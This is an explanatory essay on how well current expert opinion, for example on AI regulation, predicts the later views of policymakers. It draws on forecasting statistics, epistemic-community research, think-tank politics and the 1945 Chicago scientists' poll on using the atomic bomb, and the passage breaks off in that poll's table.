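# How Well Current Expert Opinion Predicts the Views of Future Policymakers on Transformative Technology

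## What does it mean for expert opinion to predict policymakers' views?

Forecasts of how governments will treat a new technology often start from what experts think about it today. The reasoning is that specialists study a problem earlier and more closely than officials do, so officials will eventually hold roughly the views that specialists hold now. People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on this inference a good deal. If most researchers favour a particular safety rule this year, planners expect ministers and legislators to favour it in five or ten years. The inference could apply to any transformative technology, meaning one that people expect to change economic, military or political life as much as nuclear weapons or electricity did.

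Expert opinion is the distribution of views among people with recognised knowledge of a technology or a policy field. It overlaps with elite opinion, the views of people with unusual influence on policy, such as officials, business leaders, editors and think-tank staff, whether or not they know the subject well. Policymakers are the elected or appointed officials with formal authority over public policy, and the senior staff who act for them. How well experts' views predict policymakers' views is an empirical question, but the answer depends heavily on what "predict" means.

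### Three uses of expert opinion

Suppose that 70% of AI researchers in a survey want mandatory safety tests for large models. A forecaster might treat this as an early sign that officials will come to want the tests too. That works if experts influence officials' views, for example through the professional networks that political scientists call epistemic communities, or if both groups respond to the same evidence and the experts respond first.

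Asking the same researchers whether the legislature will require such tests by 2030 is different from asking whether it should. A researcher can strongly support the tests and still put the odds at 10%. Predicting what the legislature will do draws on knowledge of committees, parties and lobbying, which a chip designer may not have. People often confuse the two questions and read "70% of experts support it" as "it has a 70% chance".

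Experts can also serve as a sample of future officials, because some of today's professors and think-tank fellows will be deputy ministers in ten years and will bring their opinions with them. But a new government tends to appoint people who already agree with it, so the average view in the field may be a poor guide to the views of the few who get the jobs. It is an even worse guide to the views of legislators, because voters choose them.

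### Beliefs, positions, votes and laws

Policymakers' "views" can mean what they privately believe, what they say should be done (their policy position), or how they vote. All three differ from enacted law, which may itself go unenforced.

Barack Obama's record on same-sex marriage shows that a policymaker's public position can differ from his private belief. Karol (2023) notes in *How Does Party Position Change Happen?* that Obama supported same-sex marriage in 1996, dropped that stand while seeking higher office, described his position as "evolving" in 2010 and endorsed same-sex marriage in 2012. Obama's former strategist David Axelrod later wrote, as Time reported, that Obama had privately favoured it throughout the 2008 campaign. Obama replied that Axelrod was "mixing up my personal feelings with my position on the issue", as quoted in CBN's *Axelrod*. If Axelrod is right, a forecaster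 who knew Obama's private view in 2008 and expected his public position to match it would have been wrong until 2012.

Votes can mislead in the other direction. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 after a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed, Axios (2025) reported. Cruz voted with the majority, according to MeriTalk, so anyone working only from the roll call would record the ban's chief sponsor as an opponent. The House had already passed a version of the bill with the ban, but the law that President Trump signed on July 4 did not include it, as Inside Privacy recounts.

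A president's position doesn't determine policy either. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to, while Congress had stalled on federal rules. Control of the agenda explains part of the gap between votes and outcomes. Cayton (2017) describes members of Congress as superficially responsive to their districts while letting party leaders decide which policies get considered and succeed.

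A forecast also needs to specify whose views will change, in which direction, and when. Representative Bella Abzug introduced the first gay rights bill in Congress in 1974 and had only one co-sponsor. Someone who predicted then that legislators would come to support gay rights would have been right about the direction. But support grew over decades and almost entirely in one party. Karol reports that all Democratic members of Congress now support these rights, whereas House Republicans opposed same-sex marriage by 169 to 39 in December 2022, even though 55% of Republican identifiers favoured it in surveys. The prediction would have been of little use to anyone who needed to know when support would grow or which party to approach.

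### What a correlation of 0.8 is worth

A survey in 2022 might ask experts about twenty policy proposals, and a survey in 2026 might ask officials about the same twenty. Each proposal would then have two figures, the share of experts in favour in 2022 and the share of officials in favour in 2026. The correlation between these figures across the proposals is a lagged correlation. It is 1 if the proposals fall on a rising straight line when plotted, and 0 if there is no linear relation. If it were 0.8, its square would be 0.64, so expert support would account for 64% of the variation in officials' later support, which would look like impressive foresight.

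If officials' own answers to a 2022 survey also correlated 0.8 with their later ones, a forecaster could have done just as well without consulting experts, by assuming that officials' views would not change. Meteorologists call this kind of prediction a persistence forecast, and the Glossary of Meteorology's *persistence forecast* entry describes its use as a standard for judging the skill of other methods. Expert opinion has to predict policymakers' later views more accurately than a persistence forecast does.

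Whether the expert survey adds anything depends on a third number, the correlation between experts and officials in 2022. Call it $r_{EO}$, and let $r_E$ and $r_O$ be the correlations of experts' and officials' earlier answers with officials' later ones. The share of variation that the two earlier surveys explain together is

$$R^2 = \frac{r_E^2 + r_O^2 - 2\,r_E\,r_O\,r_{EO}}{1 - r_{EO}^2}.$$

With $r_E = r_O = 0.8$ and $r_{EO} = 0.9$, this gives about 0.67, compared with 0.64 for the officials' survey alone. This three-point gain is small, and with only twenty proposals, chance would produce one at least that large about one time in five even if the experts added nothing.

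A larger gain could still be spurious. Surveys of officials are often small and noisy. If the officials' 2022 survey measures their support badly, the expert survey can act as a second measure of that support and appear to add information beyond it. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed with simulations that the usual regression methods produce false positives of this kind at extremely high rates under conditions common in psychology.

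Expert opinion can predict officials' views without influencing them. Psychologists who want to know whether intelligence drives school achievement or the reverse compare the lagged correlations in both directions, a design that *A Cross-Lagged Panel Analysis of Psychometric Intelligence and Achievement in Reading* explains. Similarly, if officials' views in 2022 match experts' views in 2026 as closely as experts' views in 2022 match officials' views in 2026, the experts may be following the officials. Even this comparison is weak evidence of cause. *Inconclusive prospective associations between maternal emotional expressiveness and children's callous-unemotional traits* gives a constructed case in which one variable has an apparent effect of 0.33 on another's later value, after adjustment for the earlier value, but no direct effect. The uncertainty about cause matters to advocates who hope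 to move officials by persuading experts, but not to forecasters, who only need expert opinion to predict officials' views.

### Levels and changes

Expert opinion can correlate highly with policymakers' later views because some proposals are much more popular than others. Nearly everyone likes research funding, for example, while hardly anyone likes a total ban. Those differences last for years, so any informed group's answers will reproduce them. The invented figures below show that a high correlation can require little foresight.

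| Proposal | Experts in favour, 2022 | Officials in favour, 2022 | Officials in favour, 2026 | Officials' change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | 30% | 20% | 18% | −2 |
| Licensing | 35% | 40% | 46% | +6 |
| Mandatory tests | 70% | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| Research funding | 75% | 80% | 82% | +2 |

Expert support in 2022 has a correlation of 0.89 with officials' support in 2026. Yet officials moved away from the experts on all four proposals. Their support fell on proposals that experts had favored more than they did, and rose on those that experts had favored less. The persistence forecast, which assumes that officials' views stay the same, has a correlation of 0.99 with their support in 2026.

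A better test is whether the initial gap between experts and officials predicts which way officials then move. But this test can also overstate how well experts predict officials' views. If the first survey happens to understate officials' support for something, experts will look further ahead of officials than they are, and officials will seem to catch up when a later survey corrects the error.

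Persistence is sometimes the wrong benchmark too. Weather forecasters also use the long-run average, called climatology. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* reports general agreement that the more accurate of the two should be the standard. A blend of both is more accurate than either. The political equivalent of climatology is a base rate, such as the share of similar proposals that legislatures have adopted.

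### Scoring a forecast

Correlations suit surveys, but forecasts stated as probabilities are usually measured with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose an expert gives a 70% chance that a minister will endorse licensing within a year, and a 40% chance that parliament will pass it in that time. The minister endorses it, but parliament does not act. The expert scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ on the minister and $(0.4-0)^2 = 0.16$ on parliament, an average of 0.125, where lower is better. A strict persistence forecast, which gives a 0% chance of change on both, scores 1 and 0, an average of 0.5.

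But if the minister had stayed silent, the expert would have scored 0.49 and 0.16, an average of 0.325, and persistence would have scored a perfect 0. With only two questions, we can't distinguish a good forecaster from one who was lucky in the choice of year. A fair comparison requires many questions from both quiet and turbulent periods.

### Changed minds and changed faces

When a legislature's views shift, either the same people changed their minds (conversion) or different people took office (replacement). For a body of constant size the arithmetic is simple. Let $\alpha$ be the share of members who stay, $S_1$ and $S_2$ the stayers' support before and after, $D_1$ the support among those who left and $N_2$ the support among newcomers. Then

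$$\text{change} = \underbrace{\alpha(S_2 - S_1)}_{\text{conversion}} + \underbrace{(1-\alpha)(N_2 - D_1)}_{\text{replacement}}.$$

If 70 of 100 members stay and their support rises from 40% to 60%, conversion adds 14 percentage points to total support. If the 30 who left were 30% in favour and their successors are 70% in favour, replacement adds another 12, so total support rises from 37% to 63%.

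Karol used a fuller version of this formula, with an extra term for changes in a party's size, to study Democrats' co-sponsorship of anti-discrimination bills between 1975 and 2004. Conversion made up between 56% and 73% of the net change, depending on the chamber and the bill. Turnover accounts for more of the change over longer periods. New members accounted for most of the reversal between the House votes of 1993 and 2010 on the ban on openly gay people serving in the military, because so few of the earlier members remained. Karol argues that these calculations understate conversion because they assume that none of the members who left would have changed their minds. Even a few conversions can decide a vote. Seven senators had switched sides by 2010, and the repeal would have failed if four of them had kept their old position.

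The choice between votes and stated positions affects this too. *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder, 2022) examined the growing distance between the two American parties. In roll-call votes, about half of the recent growth appeared to come from sitting members becoming more extreme. But in candidates' answers to a fixed set of survey questions from 1996 to 2008, virtually all of it came from new members replacing old ones. Votes also reflect what leaders put on the agenda, while the survey questions stayed the same. However, only about 28% of the period's House members had answered the survey twice.

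These findings conflict with Karol's less than they seem to, because a politician can keep the same overall left-right position and still reverse on one issue. Karol found more conversion on the earlier bill and suggests that the newness of the issue may explain it. If so, conversion should be likely on a new technology, and experts' arguments may matter. Where views change mainly through replacement, a forecaster would do better to study elections and appointments.

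### Why transformative technology is a hard case

Few technologies have been on the scale of nuclear weapons or electricity, so there are only a handful of cases that show how often officials follow experts on such technologies. Officials also have few settled opinions on which to base a forecast. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reported that in a poll of 40 Ohio legislators, 38% were undecided about whether government should use AI more, and between a fifth and a quarter of each party could not say who should regulate it.

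Opinions held this loosely can change quickly. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later, with the release of ChatGPT in between. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Few officials leave office in a single year, so most of the increase probably came from officials changing their minds, unless the second survey happened to reach a different sort of official. A persistence forecast, which assumes that views stay the same, would have done badly. That leaves more room for experts to beat it, but experts in early 2022 were judging the AI systems of that time, and their own answers could go out of date just as quickly.

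Agreement among officials at this stage can also be too vague to predict much. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, about 2% of those they had invited. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties differed on how to do it, with 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferring formal regulation. The researchers attribute the early agreement partly to the lack of party cues and settled coalitions on a new issue. The agreement was already fragile. In 2021, Colorado's legislature had passed a law on AI in insurance pricing on a straight party-line vote.

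## Why do experts and policymakers come to share views?

Officials who have no settled opinion about a new technology may adopt the views of experts. But officials may also hire experts who already agree with them, or both groups may react to the same accident. The explanation matters to forecasters because it determines whose views will change first. If experts persuade officials, a shift in expert opinion this year is an early sign of a shift among officials. But if officials choose experts who agree with them, the same shift may only reflect a new government's choice of experts.

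### Persuasion under uncertainty

The best-known account of how experts persuade governments comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In his *Introduction* to a journal's special issue, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem and what would reduce it, and standards for judging evidence. They also share a policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices directed at the problem in the belief that this will improve human welfare.

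The atmospheric scientists who campaigned to protect the ozone layer are a standard example. They thought the layer was worth protecting, believed that chlorofluorocarbon gases were destroying it, tested that belief using the methods of their science, and pressed governments to restrict the gases.

Most professions are not epistemic communities by Haas's definition. Economists share training and methods but disagree about what governments should do, though a subgroup such as the Keynesians may qualify. Interest groups share goals but not a causal theory. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermines their causal beliefs, which a trade association is unlikely to do. AI researchers as a whole look more like economists. Those who persuade officials may be a much smaller network whose views differ from the average in a survey of the whole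 profession.

In Haas's account, experts gain influence when a discovery or crisis leaves leaders unsure what will happen, and even which policy would serve their own interests. Leaders can't tell who their allies will be, so the usual political calculations give little guidance and they turn to experts. The experts explain causes and effects, which can change what leaders think they want. Experts also rule out options they consider unworkable, so leaders choose from a shorter list. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where they keep applying their ideas after the crisis.

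*Knowledge, Power, and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) collects case studies in which experts led governments, though often not for long. When a trade agreement on services first came up, most governments didn't understand the issue or know whether they would gain from an agreement. William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis argue that a community of services experts convinced them that they might. Once governments understood their interests and domestic groups had mobilised, bargaining power influenced their choices more than the experts did.

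M. J. Peterson found an even shorter period of influence in whaling. Whale biologists shaped particular policies only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Industry managers had more influence before then, and environmentalists had more afterwards. The biologists' views in 1970 would have been a fair guide to the stricter management rules of 1974 but probably a poor one to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling. Throughout, the biologists kept enough influence to block the most extreme proposals on either side.

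Such cases suggest that experts lead officials when an issue is new and officials are still working out what they want. We can't infer from them how often experts succeed, because scholars tend to study episodes in which experts were prominent. Haas also accepts that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve, and that when experts split into factions, politicians tend to decide on political grounds.

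### Why some communities have more influence

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that scholars had treated these communities as either present or absent, when they vary in strength. Cross hypothesizes that more cohesive communities have more influence on policy. Cohesion depends on professionalism, which Cross proposes to measure by how competitively members are selected and trained, how often and how informally they meet, how far they share professional norms, and how strong their common culture is. A community need not score highly on all four.

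According to Cross, for example, European Union ambassadors tend to persuade their governments of the benefits of common action. They do this even though their governments instruct them and can punish them for disobeying, which gives them good reason to bargain hard. When senior EU military officers receive instructions that would break a consensus, they often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

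If Cross is right, 70% support among researchers who rarely meet should matter less than 70% support in a group that trained together and talks every week. But Cross offers this as a hypothesis for future comparative research, and also notes that governments sometimes assemble expert groups themselves. In those cases, government backing could give a group both its cohesion and its influence.

Cross also doubts that experts need a crisis to influence policy. Uncertainty is close to constant in international affairs, and officials who consult experts after a shock don't necessarily follow their advice. Sometimes the experts' own views change. Scientists disagreed for decades about whether a microbe or foul air caused cholera, and their eventual agreement in the late 1890s allowed governments to adopt the first international sanitary guidelines. Growing agreement among experts would have been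 a useful leading indicator of policy in that case.

Ronald Krebs, one of the critics Cross answers, thinks experts may dominate technical questions, such as the consequences of pollution, while leaders form their views on basic political questions in other ways. Cross replies that many experts work inside government and so have direct access to decisions, but access alone doesn't settle whether Krebs is right. If he is even partly right, expert opinion on AI should better predict how officials will want to test a model than whether they will want to restrict its maker.

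### Experiments on persuasion

Unlike case studies, experiments can rule out the possibility that officials would have reached the same view on their own, because the researchers decide at random which officials hear the evidence.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they revised their beliefs after hearing them. They valued studies with larger samples more highly, but on average didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. In the other, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get people to pay their taxes, which raised the probability that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points. Unless the information put some mayors off, about one municipality in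 ten changed its practice because of the evidence. That is a large effect for a short briefing, but it didn't affect what most municipalities did.

Reminder letters are cheap and politically uncontroversial. Lee (2022), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested more contentious subjects in a national survey of American state and local policymakers. Lee presented established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some would be unwelcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. Lee compared officials who had seen the evidence with those who hadn't, and the same officials' answers before and after seeing it. In both comparisons, beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence, including when it was awkward for the official's own party.

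Officials may still learn the wrong amount. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants estimated a programme's effect, saw results from studies, and estimated again. The benchmark was Bayes' rule, which says how far new evidence should move a belief. For an official whose prior estimate is $m_0$ with variance $v_0$, and a study that finds $x$ with variance $v$, the new estimate should be

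$$m_1 = \frac{m_0/v_0 + x/v}{1/v_0 + 1/v}.$$

Suppose an official expects school meals to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, give or take 2, and a study finds 6, also give or take 2. The official should revise the estimate to 4. If the study were smaller and its margin of error were 6, the official should revise it only to 2.4. Vivalt and Coville found that people took too little account of such differences in precision, a bias they call variance neglect. People also responded more to good news than to bad, which they call asymmetric optimism. If officials show the same optimism about a new technology, they will respond more to an expert's promise of benefits than to an equally well-founded warning.

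These experiments show that experts can persuade officials, which critics of the epistemic-communities literature had reason to doubt. They are weaker evidence about how a president would decide on AI. The officials were mostly local or attended development workshops, and the researchers gave them a clear finding from completed studies. A president hears from experts with conflicting findings, and has a party, donors and foreign governments to consider. There are also no completed trials of technologies that don't exist yet. Finally, the researchers made sure the evidence reached the officials, which may be the hardest step in real life.

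### Waiting for an opening

Even persuaded officials may do nothing for years. Kingdon (1984) explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, using 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. Kingdon described three largely independent streams: events and statistics draw attention to problems, specialists develop and discuss proposals, and elections, national mood and pressure groups change what is politically possible. A proposal has its best chance when the three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window, and an advocate is ready to connect them.

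Specialists spend years getting colleagues and officials used to an idea before a policy window opens, which is a period when the idea could be adopted. Proposals survive those years if they look technically feasible, fit the values of people in the field, and seem likely to be affordable and acceptable to the public. Some windows open on schedule, as when a programme comes up for renewal, while others follow a disaster or a change of administration. They close quickly, and a rival proposal may be adopted first.

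In Haas's account, officials seek advice after a crisis, whereas in Kingdon's, specialists prepare their advice beforehand and wait for a problem it fits. Under Kingdon's account, forecasting what officials will support is a separate problem from forecasting when they will support it. Politicians and their appointees do most to decide which subjects get attention, while less visible specialists, including academics, career officials and legislative staff, do more to supply the policy alternatives.

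Invented numbers show how much the timing matters. If a suitable window has a 10% chance of opening each year, and officials always take up the experts' proposal when it opens, the chance that they do so within five years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^5 \approx 41\%.$$

If policymakers choose a rival proposal half the time, the annual chance that they adopt the experts' proposal falls to 5% and the five-year chance to about 23%. Even if experts were entirely united throughout, their agreement would be a good guide to the content of the eventual policy but nearly useless for predicting the year it would come.

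### Experts who take office

Experts don't have to persuade officials if they become officials themselves, though they mainly take staff jobs. Haas reports that the US federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983, by which time scientists, engineers and computer specialists made up 15% of its white-collar workforce. In a worldwide count that Haas cites, only 9.5% of ministers who served between 1945 and 1981 were specialists, mostly engineers and agronomists. So expert opinion should predict the views of an agency's senior staff better than those of the minister above them.

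Patrick Porter, a scholar of international security, argues that careers are a central reason American foreign policy changes so little. In the Belfer Center's *How the U.S. Foreign Policy Establishment Constrains American Grand Strategy*, he describes a revolving door between government, think tanks, universities, foundations and company boards. A president who wants a new foreign policy must then choose between experienced people who will defend the old one, newcomers who may be incompetent, and a mixture that may be incoherent. After the 2016 election, Steve Bannon, then Donald Trump's strategist, complained that without Trump's opponents and the neoconservatives, it was "not a deep bench".

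Officials also become experts, which complicates any attempt to use expert opinion as an early indicator of policymakers' views. Officials who leave government join think tanks, where surveys count them as experts. Their answers may reflect the last administration's views. If their party returns to power and reappoints them, their answers will also match the next administration's views, and experts will appear to have anticipated a policy that the same people brought back into government.

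Appointments can also align policy with expert opinion without changing the leader's mind. Porter's 2018 War on the Rocks article, *Crisis and Conviction*, reports that Trump personally wanted to withdraw troops from Afghanistan, South Korea and Syria. When he complained that his advisers wanted troops everywhere, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis answered, "You have no choice", and prevailed. Foreign-policy experts' opinions would have predicted American deployments well that year, but would have been a poor guide to the president's own views. Porter added that a re-elected and less constrained Trump might hire less experienced outsiders who shared his views. Expert opinion predicts appointees' views only while leaders recruit from the same group of experts that the forecaster surveyed.

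### Choosing experts who already agree

Selection occurs when officials fund, appoint or cite experts because of the views those experts already hold. It can produce near-unanimity among the experts around a government without changing anyone's mind. Let $p$ be the share of a field that agrees with the official, and suppose the official is $k$ times as likely to consult someone who agrees as someone who doesn't. The share of agreement among the experts consulted is

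$$\frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)}.$$

If 30% of a field agrees with a minister about a policy, and the minister is ten times as likely to consult an expert who agrees as one who doesn't, about 81% of the advisers will agree with the minister. A journalist who counted only the advisers would report an expert consensus for the policy, even though 70% of the field rejects it.

Reverse causation goes further, in that experts change their views, or what they say in public, because of what officials think. Friedman and Logan (2016) argue in *Why Washington Doesn't Debate Grand Strategy* that both effects are strong in American foreign policy. Politicians mostly want think tanks to validate decisions they have already made, since an endorsement from an apparently independent scholar helps them sell a policy. Rory Stewart, an expert on Afghanistan who opposed the 2009 troop increase there, compared being consulted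 about it to being asked whether a driver should wear a seatbelt while driving off a cliff. He could recommend the seatbelt, and officials could then say they had consulted him.

Money and ambition add to the pressure. Some think tanks depend on government contracts, and the funder usually sets the question. Many analysts hope for a government job and avoid offending either party's leaders. The timing of think tanks' shifts on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan supports this account. According to Friedman and Logan, left-leaning think tanks began openly supporting an end to the wars only after the public and leading Democrats had turned against them. A forecaster who relied on those think tanks would have learned of the change in policymakers' views late.

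University scholars are a useful comparison because officials have less control over scholars' careers. In 2007, about 80% of American international-relations academics said they had opposed the Iraq war at the outset. In early February 2003, only 4% of guests discussing the possible war on the nightly television news expressed scepticism about its wisdom. Some academics may have misremembered, and not every television guest was an expert, but the gap is very large. In 2004–05, 49% of the academics wanted to cut defence spending and 10% wanted to raise it. By 2008–09 the figures were 64% and 6%, but President Obama then increased defence spending.

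The academics' independence therefore made them poor predictors of what the government would do. Friedman and Logan think the academics were mostly right on the merits, though both authors had worked at the Cato Institute, a think tank whose scholars opposed the Iraq war. They also concede that liberal politics explains some of the academics' scepticism.

Haas acknowledged in 1992 that leaders sometimes seek expert advice to lend legitimacy to a policy they want for other reasons, and to have someone to blame if it fails. But he added that experts called in for political reasons may still steer policy towards their own goals. Cross notes that the US government initially selected the members of the American arms-control community, which shows how hard it is to separate the selection of experts from their influence.

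Aaronson and Moreno (2025) write in *Lost in Translation* that officials struggling to keep up with AI tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in it, and who often have a direct interest in how governments regulate it. They also examined public consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 comments respectively, and found little sign that officials responded to the comments. Officials who come to agree with "experts" may therefore have heard mostly from companies, so a forecaster needs to separate expert influence from business influence.

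### Reacting to the same events

Experts and officials may also agree because they live through the same events, without anyone persuading, appointing or funding anyone else. If experts' and officials' views each have a correlation of 0.9 with some common cause, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other will be $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. That is as high as the correlation between experts' earlier views and officials' later ones, which looked like impressive foresight.

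Experts and policymakers may come to share views because they observe the same events. The local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed before and after ChatGPT's release could try the system themselves and see that AI had improved without experts telling them. Experts may still have contributed to the officials' growing support for regulation. Views on security threats can form in a similar way. In the 2016 Chicago Council surveys that Smeltz describes in *The Foreign Policy Blob Is Bigger Than You Think*, similar majorities of foreign-policy opinion leaders and of the public rated terrorism and nuclear proliferation as critical threats, although most of the public had presumably not read the experts' reports.

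When experts and policymakers agree because of a common cause, experts' views change first only if they notice that cause sooner. They may notice it sooner when the evidence first appears in technical results that few officials read. After a public disaster, everyone learns at the same time, so experts have no lead. Haas points out that the causes of agreement can overlap, because experts sometimes produce the shock themselves by publishing a discovery that reaches the news.

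Comparing countries can help show whether experts persuaded policymakers or both groups were responding to the same causes. The studies in Haas's special issue tried to compare policymakers over time, and between countries with and without an active expert community. If officials in both kinds of country adopt the same view at the same time, the experts probably weren't responsible. If only officials in contact with the experts adopt it, persuasion is more plausible, although their governments may have welcomed the experts because they were already sympathetic.

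Shared causes that change slowly are harder to detect. Friedman and Logan trace American elites' support for military dominance to the country's wealth, geography and military strength, which make an ambitious foreign policy affordable and keep its costs remote from most voters. An ISSF review of Stephen Walt's work notes that John Mearsheimer traces American activism abroad to a deeply rooted liberalism. On either account, experts and officials could agree for decades without influencing each other much, and expert opinion would reliably predict official opinion until the underlying condition changed.

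### Conformity or knowledge?

Porter explains the American case by a combination of careers and habit. He argues that since at least the 1960s, a cohesive class of foreign-policy experts has treated American primacy, the pursuit of unrivalled military and political dominance, as beyond question. Critics call this class "the Blob", a name that Ben Rhodes, an adviser to Obama, gave it. Its members debate how to maintain primacy but dismiss alternatives to it as foolish or isolationist. They interpreted the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008 as reasons to seek more dominance.

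*Why U.S. Grand Strategy has not Changed* (Porter, 2018) uses Bill Clinton's presidency and Donald Trump's first eighteen months in office as test cases. Clinton campaigned on change and took office just after the Soviet Union collapsed, when there were strong calls to reduce commitments abroad. His administration kept and expanded NATO after what Porter calls a perfunctory debate, and used force more often than most of its predecessors since Truman. Porter concludes that the foreign policy establishment prevailed on the fundamentals in both cases, and that change would take a shock large enough to discredit existing assumptions and a president willing to accept the political damage.

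Two presidencies are a small sample, and continuity may have other explanations. One possibility is that the policy was good, as Hal Brands, Peter Feaver and William Inboden argued in a 2020 article excerpted in the LBJ School's *Foreign Affairs* notice. They describe the establishment as a storehouse of professional wisdom that is more open-minded and accountable than its critics allow, and that has had some famous failures but many quiet successes. Friedman and Logan quote an earlier statement by Feaver that radical critiques of American policy are "known, considered, and rejected".

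Critics answered that this confuses a group of people with a body of knowledge. Responsible Statecraft's *'The Blob' strikes back, and misses* (2020) objected to treating any challenge to the establishment as hostility to expertise. Friedman and Logan reason that if primacy had won the argument, its supporters in Washington should be able to cite the scholarship behind it or explain what is wrong with the scholarship against it, and they seldom do either. This is fairly weak evidence against Feaver's account, because practitioners rarely cite academic work on anything and may be right without knowing the research.

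Public opinion doesn't settle the dispute either. Smeltz reports that Americans in 2016 broadly shared the experts' support for alliances, trade and an active role abroad. Career incentives in Washington can hardly explain the public's support. The gap was wider on particular commitments. In November 2009, Pew found that 50% of Council on Foreign Relations members wanted more troops in Afghanistan, compared with 32% of the public. Career pressure and greater knowledge may each explain some of that difference, but neither side in the dispute has measured how much.

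A forecaster can still make use of the argument without deciding it. People who share training, employers and incentives also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred independent judges. If the errors of any two members of a group of $n$ have correlation $\rho$, their average is about as informative as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With 100 experts and a correlation of only 0.2, that is fewer than five.

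Conformity also keeps the views of experts and officials stable together. Neither group leads the other, and while the consensus lasts, simply predicting that officials' views won't change will work about as well as an expert survey. The survey may make the forecaster overconfident, because open dissent is rarer than private doubt. Friedman and Logan describe people in Washington who outwardly adopt primacy without being fully convinced, which encourages others to do the same. Such agreement can collapse quickly once dissent becomes safe, and a survey that records only people's public positions will give little warning.

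### When officials consult AI

All of these accounts assume that people carry ideas from experts to officials, which is becoming less true as officials turn to AI. Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 people in American federal policymaking in 2026, and 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported that this put AI on par with traditional sources such as experts and web searches. Six in ten said they used AI at least once a day, most often for background research.

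Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports a survey conducted from February 3 to April 20 whose sample included "key opinion formers" as well as policymakers and their staff, so some respondents may have been experts themselves. Respondents who said that AI informs their perspective also did not necessarily mean that it had changed their minds.

AI systems learn much of what they know from documents that experts wrote, so experts may be reaching officials indirectly. A scholar with no contacts in Washington could influence a briefing note if a staff member working on it asks an AI system that draws on the scholar's work. That would weaken the advantage that Cross attributes to cohesive groups with good access. It would also make experts' influence harder to trace, since the staff member may never learn whose argument the answer repeats.

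Experts and policymakers use the same AI systems. If both groups get background information from a few models, their views could converge without any contact between them, and a forecaster who surveyed both would be counting one source twice. Officials can also still select the advice they want, by phrasing a question to invite a welcome answer or asking again until they get one. When the subject is AI regulation, the companies that build the systems have a stake in the answer, as the experts described by Aaronson and Moreno often do.

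The change is uneven across parties. In the Penta survey, 69% of Republican policymakers used AI daily, compared with 57% of Democrats, and 30% of Republicans found it helpful in shaping their perspectives, compared with 23% of Democrats. Democrats were more than twice as likely to avoid it entirely (13% compared with 5%). If these differences persist, forecasters may need to ask which sources each party's staff consult before assuming that an expert argument will reach both.

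## How did the nuclear arms-control consensus form, and did it foretell policy?

Nuclear weapons provide one of the longest records for testing these accounts of why experts and officials agree. Scientists were advising the American government about the bomb before anyone had exploded one, often in writing, and historians can now compare much of that advice with what presidents did. Expert opinion predicted policy better at some times than at others. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting missile defences used ideas that American specialists had worked out about twelve years earlier, but a forecast based on expert opinion in 1945 or 1949 would have been badly wrong.

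### The bomb and Japan, 1945

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, advised against dropping it on Japan without warning. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they proposed that the United States first demonstrate it in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, and that without an agreement an arms race would start at once.

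Most of their colleagues seem to have agreed about the demonstration. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported a secret ballot of 150 scientists held in July 1945, which is about the closest thing to a modern expert survey from the period.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
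| Give an experimental demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

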